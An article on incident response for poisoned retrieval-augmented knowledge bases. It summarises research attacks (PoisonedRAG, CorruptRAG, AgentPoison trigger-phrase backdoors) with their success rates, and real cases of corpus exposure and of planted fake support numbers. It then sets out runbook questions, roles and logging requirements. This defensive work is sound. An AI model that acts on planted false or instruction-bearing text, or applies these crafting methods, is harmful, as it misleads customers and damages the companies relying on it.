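# Incident response for poisoned knowledge bases: what the runbook must answer and how to rehearse it

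## How a knowledge base is poisoned, and why deleting the text does not end the incident

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI assistant answers from a store of documents as well as from what its language model learned in training. When a user asks a question, software searches the store for the few passages closest to the question and gives them to the model with the question. The store is called the knowledge base, or sometimes the corpus. A company can correct or extend it at any time without retraining the model, which is much of the design's appeal. This also means that anyone able to edit the documents can alter the assistant's answers.

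An attacker poisons a knowledge base by planting or altering text in it so that the assistant gives the answers the attacker wants. A team can delete the poisoned text in seconds once it knows which text that is. By then, customers may have acted on the false answers, and other parts of the system may hold copies of them.

### From document to answer

The system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. The ingestion process collects documents and cuts them into chunks, passages short enough to search and quote separately. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, used Wikipedia passages of about 100 words. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The embeddings go into an index, which the system searches.

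For what happens when a question arrives, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, give a compact description. The system embeds the question Q and scores each text T in the store:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. The system selects the k texts with the highest scores, the "top k", and assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, these texts and the question. The model writes its answer from that prompt.

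The retrieval score measures how closely a chunk resembles the question, not whether it is true, so a false chunk outranks a true one that resembles the question less. There is often little to stop the false chunk after that, because RAG systems trust retrieved text but not the user's question, although both end up in the same prompt (Schneider, 2026, *RAG security*). The index also holds its own copy of every chunk, so correcting the original document changes no answers until the next ingestion run.

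### What counts as poisoning

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines knowledge poisoning as the insertion of malicious content into documents, files, graphs or an assistant's memory before retrieval, and notes that the payload can persist across queries and sessions. Because it persists, a poisoned chunk acts in the session of any user whose question retrieves it, even though that user has typed nothing unusual, whereas an injection typed into the chat acts in the session of the person who typed it.

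Poisoning training data is a different problem from poisoning a knowledge base. *TRIS* (2026) explains that classical data poisoning targets the training pipeline, whereas poisoning at the retrieval stage requires only access to the corpus. Zou and colleagues add that an attacker who went through training would have to compromise a model or a retriever, which is hard when a company such as Meta or Google released it. The difference is mostly good news for incident responders, because retrieval-stage poisoning leaves the model unharmed and the fault is in a text that they can find and remove.

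Some poisoned texts contain instructions that the model may follow, for example to recommend one product over its rivals. Others contain only false statements, such as the example in *PoisonedRAG* of a text that leads the model to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. Plain falsehoods are harder to catch because they have none of the features that command filters detect. *PoisonedRAG* cites earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions very reliably, with few false alarms. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests texts that present the attacker's answer as a recent update to a previously accepted one. These are especially awkward because real policy changes read the same way, and a company's document store contains many of them.

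The routes in are mostly the ones that legitimate text takes:

- An attacker edits a wiki page, with their own account or a stolen one. For public wikis, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents were open to malicious editing.
- Someone uploads a file to a shared folder that the ingestion process reads.
- A customer writes the text into a support ticket, and the company later indexes resolved tickets as answers.
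- The ingestion process crawls a web page that the attacker controls.
- An insider with ordinary editing rights makes the change.

### How little text is enough

*PoisonedRAG* was the first systematic demonstration of knowledge base poisoning, and its set-up still shapes the field. Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add a few texts to the knowledge base but could not read the rest of it or query the model. They reasoned that a poisoned text must meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top k for the target question, and the model must produce the attacker's answer when given the text. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but would not answer it. The team therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

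The attack success rate is the share of target questions to which the system gave the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, adding five poisoned texts per question to 2,681,468 clean ones produced a 97% success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. Five rival attacks stayed below 70%. Paraphrasing and screening for statistically odd text were insufficient defences. The conference version, *PoisonedRAG* (2025), keeps the main claim of 90% success with five poisoned texts per question in a store of millions.

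The size of the store offers almost no protection. But the experiment favored the attacker, as Korn points out. With five poisoned texts and a top k of five, attacker text could fill the whole context, so the experiment tested whether a model follows the text it is given, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly notes that attacks of this type work only when more poisoned texts are retrieved than texts with the correct answer. Its own attack, CorruptRAG, uses a single text per question that describes the correct answer as outdated. According to Korn's summary, it had a success rate of 95% to 97% on Natural Questions.

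Korn then tested how much the result depends on the system around the model. He planted one poisoned document per question, retrieved ten documents per question, and ran 921 questions through four designs that all used GPT-5-mini. He measured the attack's success rate only on questions that a design answered correctly on clean data. The ordinary retrieve-then-answer pipeline gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time. A "recursive" design, in which the model uses program code to work through all the material on a topic, did so 24.4% of the time. The two were about equally accurate before the attack, answering about 92% of questions correctly. A third design, which gives each document to a separate agent and lets the agents debate, failed to answer 41.4% of questions even on clean data, though Korn warns that his version differs from the original.

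He also compared the optimised attack with a naturally written false passage. In three of the four designs, most of the optimised text's advantage, once the system had retrieved it, came from its argument rather than its ranking. A defence that only inspects rankings would therefore miss most of what makes these texts effective. *ToxicRAG* provides similar evidence, since its poisoned documents influenced answers without being the highest-ranked texts retrieved.

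These rates may not carry over to a company's assistant today. Korn's attacker did not adapt to the design under attack, so the sturdier designs may look better than they are. His questions are about facts in Wikipedia, many of which the model may know from training, but no model has independent knowledge of one shop's returns policy to check a false document against. The rates could also be lower with some models. Korn reports that RAG Security Bench, a comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences, found systems built on Anthropic's Claude markedly more resistant than others. *ToxicRAG* used four small models, 100 questions per dataset and only samples of each corpus. None of these experiments ran on a flagship model of late 2026. A company can safely plan for one document being enough, but should not rely on any particular percentage.

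### Cases outside the laboratory

In early 2026, outsiders could write to the knowledge bases of two large consultancies. CISA's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026), a vulnerability record from the US cybersecurity agency, describes interfaces that required no login. An attacker who knew some additional parameters could read from the corpus or inject content into it. The service restricted network access and began enforcing authentication on 25 March 2026. The record lists exploitation as "none".

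The other case is McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an autonomous attack agent from the security firm CodeWall attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026, found 22 interfaces that required no login, and used a flaw in one of them to gain read and write access to the production database. That database held 3.68 million chunks and the 95 system prompts that steer the assistant. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the attack took two hours, though this is the firm's account of its own work and should be read with some caution. According to ig.technology, McKinsey replied that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence of compromised client data. Response teams should worry that, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, an attacker could have rewritten the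 prompts with a single database command and left none of the usual traces.

Those two cases are exposures, with no known poisoning. Poisoning has been confirmed on the open web, which many assistants search as if it were their knowledge base. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, from September 2026, describes campaigns that plant false support numbers so that chatbots repeat them. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the real company. The researchers counted 374 targeted brands, but ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that this is the security firm's own count, not an independent one. Nobody has established the campaign's full extent. Microsoft observed criminals using similar methods to make AI tools recommend fake download sites for PC utilities, according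 to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*.

A related attack targets an assistant's memory of its user. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) summarises a Microsoft finding that over 50 companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to bias later recommendations. *ConfusedPilot* (Mandy, 2024) recounts how researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had already shown, in a demonstration rather than a real attack, that malicious content added to a company's own documents could manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers.

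No public post-mortem of a poisoned company knowledge base has turned up for 2025 or 2026. Some may exist that have not been found, and a company that never noticed an attack would have nothing to publish. Without a body of cases to study, we can't tell how long such attacks usually last, who tends to notice them, or which clean-up methods failed. Advice on responding therefore has to come from laboratory results, general practice in incident response, and reasoning about how these systems work.

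### What ordinary incident response assumes

The standard American reference for general incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It arranges its advice under six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting policy and roles, understanding the risks, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, from finding and analysing an attack to restoring what it damaged. Lessons from all six feed continuously into an Improvement category within Identify, including while an incident is under way. The four phases that some secondary sources attribute to Revision 3 (preparation; detection and analysis; containment,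 eradication and recovery; post-incident activity) come from Revision 2, the 2012 edition it replaced. Revision 3 also leaves out detailed procedures, on the ground that they change too fast and vary too much for one static document, so each organisation has to write its own or adapt published playbooks.

A poisoned knowledge base fits NIST's definition of an incident, which includes any occurrence that jeopardises the integrity of information without lawful authority. This is worth settling in advance, because when the researchers in the Globes story contacted affected companies, most replied that nobody had breached their internal systems, so the matter was not theirs to address.

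The fit is looser once the response begins. Of the seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues list, the closest is an attack that compromises a vendor's software before it reaches customers. In both cases the harm has already reached customers, but a software vendor can send them a patch, and there is no equivalent for a chat answer. A customer who has read that returns are free still believes it after the false text is deleted, and may have a screenshot. Copies may also persist inside the system, in an answer cache (a store of earlier answers that the assistant serves again to similar questions) or in an agent's memory. Globes reports that archived copies on the open web kept feeding AI engines after the original posts had been taken down.

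Outage monitoring also won't detect the poisoning, because the assistant still responds at its usual speed and without system errors. It may even cite a genuine company document, since the poisoned page is one, with a few false sentences in it.

An engineer who asks the customer's question and gets a correct answer has shown very little, because language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and slightly different wording can bring different chunks into the top k. OpenAI closed the report about false support numbers as "not reproducible" for this sort of reason, according to Globes, although the researchers had documented active scams.

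### An invented retailer

The figures in the worked example are for an invented retailer whose support assistant draws on 40,000 documents, split into 320,000 chunks. The assistant retrieves five chunks per query (top k = 5) and handles 10,000 sessions a day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | An attacker with a hijacked wiki account alters three documents so that they say all returns are free |
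| 1 March, 10:00 | The ingestion process indexes the altered text, which makes up four chunks |
| 10 March, 14:00 | A complaint arrives |
| 10 March, 15:00 | The team quarantines the four chunks: the assistant can no longer retrieve them, but the team keeps them as evidence |

Four chunks in 320,000 is only one in 80,000, but for a question about returns, they could fill four of the five places in the prompt, which is the majority that the older attacks needed. The payload is a false statement in the company's house style, with no embedded instruction for a filter to catch.

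The exposure window is the time from when the first poisoned text could be retrieved until none could reach a user. In this case it ran from 10:00 on 1 March to 15:00 on 10 March, or 221 hours. At 10,000 sessions a day, spread evenly, that covers about 92,000 sessions. Nobody at the company knew of the problem for the first 220 hours. The team then took one hour to act on the complaint, during which there were about 420 more sessions. At most, 92,000 sessions retrieved the false policy, since the total includes sessions about unrelated questions, such as where a parcel was.

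## The questions a runbook must answer, and who answers them

A runbook, which some organisations call a playbook, is the step-by-step procedure for one kind of incident, with named owners, commands and decision points. For a poisoned knowledge base, it must answer ten questions, listed below in roughly the order they come up. A team will work on several at once and revise early answers as later ones come in.

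The owners and deadlines are suggestions for the invented retailer. Every deadline runs from the first credible report, here the complaint at 14:00 on 10 March. The incident commander runs the response, and the document owner, here the head of returns policy, is responsible for the content. For comparison, OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), written by a panel of security practitioners for other practitioners, gives example limits for a critical incident: 15 minutes to begin containment, 4 hours to remove the cause and 8 hours to restore the service.

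| Question | Owner | Deadline | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this poisoning? | AI engineer on call, with the document owner | 15 minutes, provisional | The wrong answer, the chunk behind it and the true policy, side by side |
| What can we switch off, and who may order it? | Incident commander | Settled in advance, used within 30 minutes | A control for each level, from one chunk to the whole assistant, and the name of someone on shift who may use it |
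| Which texts are poisoned? | AI engineer | First list in 4 hours | Chunk and document identifiers, with the searches that found them |
| When did each become retrievable? | AI engineer | 4 hours | A start and end time for each chunk, from the ingestion and quarantine records |
| Which sessions did they reach? | AI engineer | First count in 8 hours, list in 24 | Session identifiers, graded by how far the text's influence went |
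| What did users or agents then do? | Customer service lead | Agents' actions in 24 hours, users' in 3 days | Returns, refunds and other actions, each marked as reversible or not |
| Did the text spread into caches, memories or new documents? | AI engineer | Caches in 4 hours, the rest in 24 | A result for every place that stores answers, including the clean ones |
| What state can we return to, and what do we lose? | Incident commander | 8 hours | A snapshot older than the first poisoned chunk, and a list of the good edits made since |
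| Whom must we tell, and by when? | Legal counsel | First decision in 24 hours, sooner where the law requires it | A list of recipients with dates, and a reason for each group left out |
| How do we know it is over? | Incident commander | Tests written in advance, signed off after the restore | The results of those tests and a named signature |

### What goes wrong without an answer

A team under pressure will act even without the answers, and each missing answer tends to lead to a different mistake. If nobody identifies the poisoning, the support desk files the complaint as a hallucination (an answer the model made up), and engineers adjust the prompt while the false text stays in the store. If nobody knows who may switch things off, the engineer on call either waits for a director, while about seven more sessions take place each minute, or shuts down the whole assistant because of four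 chunks. If the team has no full list of poisoned texts, it quarantines the one chunk behind the complaint and leaves the other three live. If it doesn't know when each text became retrievable, it reviews the sessions of 10 March and ignores those from the nine days before.

If the company doesn't know which sessions the text reached, it either writes to everyone who used the assistant in that period, including people who only asked where a parcel was, or writes to no one. If it doesn't know what users and agents did next, it charges customers for returns the assistant had told them were free. If it hasn't looked for copies of the text, it announces a fix while the answer cache still serves the old answer. If it restores a snapshot without listing what that removes, it undoes nine days of genuine corrections, and the assistant gives outdated answers instead of malicious ones. If it has no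 agreed list of whom to tell, it replies only to the customer who complained. If it has no test for the end of the incident, it closes the case after one correct answer.

Quick containment has a limited effect, despite the short deadlines for it. If the retailer had quarantined the chunks within 15 minutes, there would have been about 100 sessions between the complaint and containment instead of about 420, but roughly 91,700 had already taken place before the complaint. A runbook that covers only containment therefore addresses less than half a percent of the sessions in the exposure window.

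### A published playbook, step by step

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) contains six sample playbooks, and the one called Poison-RAG is, by its name, the closest to the retailer's case. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. The playbook's steps are:

1. Software watches new tags, the metadata labels attached to items, for suspicious patterns. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
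2. The team quarantines the item by temporarily removing it from the index.
3. The team alerts the people who curate the metadata.
4. Those people review the tags and remove, revise or approve them.
5. The team regenerates the embeddings and rebuilds the index.
6. The team logs the poisoning attempt and flags it for long-term monitoring.

The playbook is narrower than its name suggests because it derives from an attack on recommender systems that changed only tags, not titles or descriptions. The retailer's attacker changed the body of three documents, so the tag monitor would detect nothing and the response would end at the playbook's first step.

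If a team widens that step to cover the text itself, the procedure is reasonable for an item caught soon after submission, before many users have seen it. After nine days, it leaves most of the work undone. No step establishes when the item became retrievable, which sessions received it, what the users in those sessions did, or whether a cache holds copies. The alert goes only to the metadata curators. The procedure also has no step for saving a copy of the index before the rebuild, although the framework's general guidance recommends making forensic copies before containment.

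The AgentPoison playbook in the same document has the same gap, where it could matter more. AgentPoison is a laboratory attack that plants records in an agent's memory or knowledge base, which the agent retrieves when an instruction contains a chosen trigger phrase. According to the framework's summary, three agents retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time, the attack succeeded end to end at least 63% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%. In a medical example, the trigger led the agent to delete patient data. A team therefore needs to know which past requests contained the trigger, and ordinary test questions won't show this. The playbook's steps are to monitor retrieval, isolate suspicious records, alert specialists, review the records, purge them and log the incident. The specialists receive the retrieval traces, from which they could work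 out who was affected, but the playbook doesn't include that step. The playbooks for prompt injection and memory injection also include alerting specialists and logging the incident, and the memory injection playbook includes cleaning the memory, but neither includes finding earlier sessions that the attack reached.

This looks like an oversight, because the framework's general triage table includes identifying affected users and data, and its recovery guidance includes communicating clearly with those users. In its playbook for a cloud data breach, the team determines how much data the attacker took and when, then notifies regulators and customers. Breach laws require that notification, which may be why the playbook for a data breach includes it and the playbooks for false answers don't.

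A responder may never reach the general tables. In announcing the framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) described the playbooks as immediately usable and said that each included triage criteria. The only triage criterion in the Poison-RAG playbook is whether the monitor has flagged a tag, and the playbook does not include the question about users.

### What other guidance adds

OWASP defines the blast radius of an AI incident to include the applications that rely on the system's output, other AI systems downstream, and the number of users, customers or business decisions that bad output influenced. It also scores an incident by its worst single dimension. This suits knowledge base poisoning, because an incident such as a false returns policy can rank as critical even though it leaks no data.

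The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man has the most useful wording. Its undated advice on AI incidents includes the question "Which users/sessions were involved?" OWASP's guide is designed to produce a number, which is enough to judge severity, but a company needs a list of users to send corrections. The Isle of Man advice also includes questions about the content retrieved, the tools called and the actions that followed.

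Its severity questions fit this kind of incident less well. They cover whether sensitive data was exposed, whether the assistant changed records or settings, and whether the system is down or running up unexpected costs. For the retailer, the answer to all three is no, because the attacker changed the documents and the assistant only repeated them. A responder who followed this advice carefully could therefore rate the incident as minor. The runbook also needs a severity question about whether the assistant has told people something false that they may act on.

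An undated community playbook, *LLM Data Poisoning Response*, includes the question of how many users received potentially compromised outputs. It also specifies who must act under given conditions and how quickly, which makes it easier to use in a hurry than most published guidance. For example, if the team suspects poisoned documents but hasn't confirmed any effect on live answers, a security engineer and the manager of the security operations centre have 30 minutes to freeze ingestion.

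But no later step produces the number of users. The first immediate action is to roll back the model, which does not fix a poisoned knowledge base. The RAG-specific steps then call for an audit of documents *added* in the suspect period. The retailer's attacker edited three existing pages, so the team would miss all three unless it also ran the scan for modified documents that the playbook lists under triage.

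### Naming the attack

The team can decide more quickly whether an incident is poisoning if everyone uses the same names for attacks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The retailer's case fits the entry *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070), in which an adversary places content in data that a RAG system indexes. The definition covers false information as well as injected instructions, so the team can use the label without finding a hidden command.

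Four neighbouring entries help a team decide where else to look:

- MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* (AML.T0066) is the writing of text designed so that users' questions will retrieve it. If the text looks crafted in this way, the attacker probably had particular questions in mind, and those are the ones to test.
- MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* (AML.T0071) hides a false document inside a regular entry, where monitoring tools miss it and nobody can delete it directly. The attacker may also forge its title, author and creation date, so a date printed inside a chunk proves nothing about when the text arrived.
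- MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers instructions planted in an agent's memory or conversation thread, which rebuilding the index won't remove.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers content placed where an agent's tools will fetch it. That content may never have been in the company's own index.

Teams should take these identifiers from ATLAS itself. The case studies in the coalition's framework present codes such as AT1050 and AT1070 as ATLAS techniques, but MITRE's own data file uses a different format, such as AML.TA0002 for a tactic. The framework is also inconsistent, using AT1040 for model inversion (recovering private training data from a model's responses) in one table and for evading safety filters in another. The community playbook uses the right format, but the code it gives, AML.T0020, is for poisoned training data, which could lead the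 team to inspect the wrong part of the system.

### When three firms hold the answers

The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) judges a company's readiness by two criteria. Observability is how far a team can monitor, in real time, the basis for the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow. Controllability is how far the team can limit the effects when something goes wrong. A team with control but little observability tends to over-react by shutting down everything, because it can't tell which file is at fault. If the team has observability but little control, it can see false answers going out but can't stop them. The institute calls the lack of both an unmanaged situation.

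Most of the ten questions depend on observability. The questions of what the team can switch off and what state it can return to depend mainly on controllability. A company can mark the questions it could not answer today to see whether it lacks observability or controllability. Apart from these two criteria, the approach book is a statement of direction, not a tested method. Its proposed remedy includes an AI "incident judge" that infers the cause of an incident and chooses the containment. The institute presents this as a future outlook, and the two criteria are useful without it.

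One of the book's hypothetical scenarios is close to the retailer's case. Company G supplies a language model, Company H fine-tunes it for call centres, and Company I uses it for customer support with a database of frequently asked questions. An attacker hides an instruction in that database, and the assistant begins telling customers that all returns are free. The claim spreads on social media, and return requests paralyse the warehouse. Company G reports that its model was working normally, and Company H finds nothing unusual in its fine-tuning logs. Company I can't establish who is responsible, so it suspends its use of AI.

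Both suppliers may well have been telling the truth. The fault was in the database, and neither had been asked about that. Company I had nobody whose job was to find out which texts the assistant had retrieved and who had changed them. In the institute's version with a better outcome, monitoring notices the edit, the system switches to a backup set of answers, and Companies G and H adjust the model's safety training and guardrails. That adjustment should help against a hidden instruction, but it would do little for the invented retailer, whose poisoned text contains only a false statement.

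The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibilities between providers and consumers. Providers, who include model developers, agent developers and API hosts, are responsible for the model's robustness, safety alignment and standard guardrails, and for the infrastructure it runs on. Consumers, who include application developers and the organisations that use their applications, are responsible for controlling prompts and context, filtering at the application level, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents. A knowledge base counts as context, so under this division the retailer must answer nearly all ten questions, even if it bought every component from someone else.

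Customers are likely to hold the company responsible for its chatbot's wrong answers, whatever caused them. According to OWASP, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement fares. The chatbot had hallucinated the policy without being attacked, so the case isn't an exact precedent for poisoning. But a passenger can't tell a hallucination from an answer based on a poisoned document, and they dealt with the airline in either case.

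The difficulty is that the firm that owns a question may not hold the evidence. If the retailer rents its assistant from a platform supplier, the supplier may keep the only retrieval logs and have the only staff able to remove a single chunk. An interface that requires no login is also a fault that the operator of the service has to find and close. The coalition's framework recommends that contracts define each firm's role in an incident. For this attack, the contract with the platform supplier should settle at least four points:

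- who may quarantine a single chunk, and how quickly the supplier will do it at night if the customer cannot
- how long the supplier keeps retrieval logs, and in what form it will hand them over
- whether the customer can obtain a snapshot of the index before anyone rebuilds it
- how soon the supplier must tell the customer if it discovers the poisoning first

The model supplier can say whether the model changed during the period, which helps rule out other explanations, but it can't say whether the returns policy is true.

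### Who does what

The coalition's framework includes a table that assigns responsibilities for AI incidents in general. The columns list the incident commander, the AI engineer, legal and compliance, and communications, and the rows list declaring the incident, investigating it, taking the model offline, communicating with outsiders and writing the post-mortem. The version below adapts the table to a poisoned knowledge base. R marks the people who do the work, A the person accountable for it, C the people the team consults and I the people it informs.

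| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Document owner | Legal | Customer service and communications | Platform supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | A | R | C | I | I | I |
| Quarantine texts | A | R | C | I | I | C |
| Switch off the whole assistant | A | R | I | C | C | C |
| List the poisoned texts and their dates | C | A/R | R | I | I | C |
| List affected sessions and copies | C | A/R | I | C | I | R |
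| Trace what users and agents did | C | R | C | C | A/R | C |
| Restore the knowledge base | A | R | R | I | I | C |
| Tell customers and authorities | C | I | C | A | R | I |
| Declare the incident over | A | R | C | C | I | I |

The document owner is the most important addition. An engineer can show which text the assistant retrieved, but only someone who knows the returns policy can tell that the text is false. The runbook should also name a deputy, because the attacker may be the owner or may have used the owner's account.

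This table splits the original's "taking the model offline" into two activities, quarantining chunks and switching off the whole assistant, because the model is not at fault and a quarantine is usually enough. The engineer still consults legal before switching off the assistant, but only informs legal of a quarantine, since the text remains as evidence and the team can restore it in minutes. For the same reason, the engineer on call should have standing permission to quarantine a handful of chunks without asking anyone first. Someone could abuse this by complaining about a true policy to have it removed, so a sensible limit is for the quarantine to lapse after a few hours unless the commander confirms it.

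Legal has a say in the search for affected sessions because the search involves reading customers' conversations. OWASP warns that storing conversation logs for analysis can raise privacy concerns. It is better to settle the rules for access before an incident than to debate them under the 24-hour deadline.

A small company will not have a separate person for each of these roles. For firms with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a group of five to seven, in which a security analyst is also the AI security specialist and a machine learning engineer splits their time between regular work and being on call. Whatever the company's size, each A in the table needs a named person and a named backup.

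## The records that must exist before the attack

The retailer's AI engineer has 24 hours to list the affected sessions. The engineer can do this only if the system was already recording which chunks it retrieved for each session on 1 March. Asking the old questions again is a poor substitute because the index has changed since then.

### What to record

The ingestion record covers what entered and left the knowledge base. The other records in this table cover what happened in each session and need a shared session key so the team can join them.

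| Record | When the system writes it | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion record | A chunk enters or leaves the index | Document identifier, chunk identifier, content hash, source, author, batch, time indexed, time removed |
| Retrieval log | The assistant searches the index | Session, time, query, chunk identifiers with their content hashes, ranks and scores, index version, embedding model version |
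| Prompt record | The system assembles a prompt | Session, the retrieved chunks that went into the prompt, their order, prompt template version, model and settings |
| Answer record | The model replies | Session, time, the raw answer |
| Cache record | The assistant reuses an earlier answer | Session, time, identifier of the original answer |
| Memory record | An agent saves something for later | Session, time, the saved text, hashes of the chunks behind it |
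| Tool record | The assistant calls a tool | Session, time, tool name, arguments, result |

The batch field groups everything that one ingestion run indexed. If the retailer's three altered pages went in with 60 others at 10:00 on 1 March, the team knows immediately which other pages to check. The time-removed field records when each chunk's exposure ended, so the team doesn't have to rely on someone remembering when they ran a command.

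The embedding model's version matters because embeddings from an old and a new model are incompatible, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. To repeat a search from early March, the team needs the model that was running then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends recording the access filter, which limits the documents a user can search. The retailer's customers all search the same documents, but two employees using an internal company assistant can ask the same question and get different chunks.

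The prompt record is necessary because many systems retrieve more than they use. A reranker, a second model that scores the retrieved chunks again, keeps only the highest-scoring few. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing attacks lost much of their effect at this step, even though the poisoned text had ranked well in the initial search. A team with only a retrieval log would count sessions in which the model never saw the poisoned text. At the retailer, all five retrieved chunks go into the prompt, so the two records match until someone adds a reranker or starts trimming long prompts.

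Serving a cached answer involves no new search, so the retrieval log has no entry for it. A customer who received the false returns policy from the cache would look unaffected. The identifier of the original answer links that customer to the chunks retrieved for that answer.

Tool records should include the arguments, since a record of a refund call is of little use without the order number and the amount. These records can't replace the retrieval log. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, points out that a log of an agent's tool calls misses anything the surrounding software fetches by itself, and that logging retrieval as a separate event fixes this.

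Citations can't replace these records either, because the model writes them itself. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested influence in *ProvenAI* by removing one retrieved document at a time and regenerating the answer. In their worked example, one cited source had only a weak effect, while seven uncited sources changed the output. The exact count matters little, because their threshold labels about half of the documents influential by design. The test also needs about 11 model runs for a question with ten documents, and they switched it off for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions. A company could still use it on a few disputed sessions if it had kept the prompts.

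### Why a document identifier is not enough

Suppose the retrieval log contains only document identifiers. A customer on 28 February got the true returns policy and a customer on 5 March got the false one, but both log entries have the same identifier for the returns page. If the attacker had restored the original wording on 9 March, anyone opening the page after the complaint would have found it correct, and the team might have dismissed the false answer as a hallucination.

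A content hash solves this problem. It is a short string that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a different one. Nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the company must also store each text under its hash. An engineer can then look up the hash in a log entry from 5 March and read the text the model received.

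Vector databases, which usually hold the index, tend not to keep this history. According to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), Pinecone, Weaviate, Chroma and Qdrant are generally built around one current embedding per document. Some offer soft deletion or basic version tracking, but none can fully establish which version was valid at a given moment. The usual update routine, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, deletes all of a document's chunks before inserting the new ones. This keeps stale fragments out of answers but also destroys the evidence unless the company has another copy. The guide also recommends attaching a version number and indexing time to every chunk, but these help only if someone has kept the old version.

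*LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) describes a system that keeps both. It holds current chunks in a fast index and every past version in a separate, cheaper store, along with the period when each version was valid and the hash of the version it replaced. An ordinary search took a median of 65 milliseconds. Prajapati gives 40 to 50 milliseconds for an index held purely in memory, a difference nobody would notice in a chat. Searching the knowledge base as it stood on a past date took 1.2 seconds.

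His test used 100 synthetic documents on a laptop, so it provides little evidence about a store of 320,000 chunks. The storage figures also look too low. He reports 1.2 MB for an index of 1,200 chunks, but the embeddings alone would take about 1.8 MB, at 384 numbers per chunk and the usual four bytes per number. His system also strips whitespace and ignores capitalization before hashing, so it can't detect an edit that changes only those. That avoids needless work during updates, but a company that wants to use the hashes as evidence should hash the exact text.

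### Text that the system writes from other text

A hash finds only exact copies of a poisoned page, so it misses the summaries, notes and descriptions that many systems write from the page and that later end up in prompts.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that blocked chunks from any document whose hash was missing from an approved list. LightRAG extracts entities and relationships from documents and gives the model descriptions of them alongside the chunks. The filter kept all poisoned chunks out of the prompt, but it didn't cover the descriptions, and every attack that still succeeded came through them. Wording from a genuine document that was not on the list also reached the prompt this way in 14 of 16 measurable cases, although none of its chunks did.

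Agent memories have the same problem. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes poison that an agent stores word for word from poison that it rewrites or stores in fragments. Only the word-for-word copy has the original hash. Any text derived from a chunk, directly or through other derived text, should therefore carry that chunk's hash. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) attaches four fields to each memory: the agent that created it, the interface it came through, a trust score from when it was written, and a history of every later change.

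Some evidence suggests that these fields help in a clean-up. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, compared seven procedures for recovering a poisoned memory store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Software that scans for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because the poison consisted of plausible false statements. The test used the paper's own format, and every automatic procedure failed when the poison was part of an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. The retailer's case looks more like this last situation, since its attacker changed a few sentences on genuine pages.

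### What current standards leave out

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve attributes that an AI system should record, from timestamps to the model's confidence. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, has a more detailed scheme. A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for searches, model calls and tool calls. The table compares both schemes with what the retailer needs.

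| What the retailer needs | Coalition for Secure AI | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `trace_id/session_id` | Conversation identifier on model calls, where available, but no such field on retrieval |
| Retrieved texts | `retrieved_docs`, with no mention of chunks, ranks or scores | Identifier and score for each document, opt-in |
| Content hash | Missing | Missing |
| Index version | Missing | Missing |
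| Chunks in the prompt | Only if `prompt_text` holds the whole prompt | Opt-in, as part of the input messages |
| Raw answer | `completion_text` | Opt-in |
| Cached answers | Missing | Missing |
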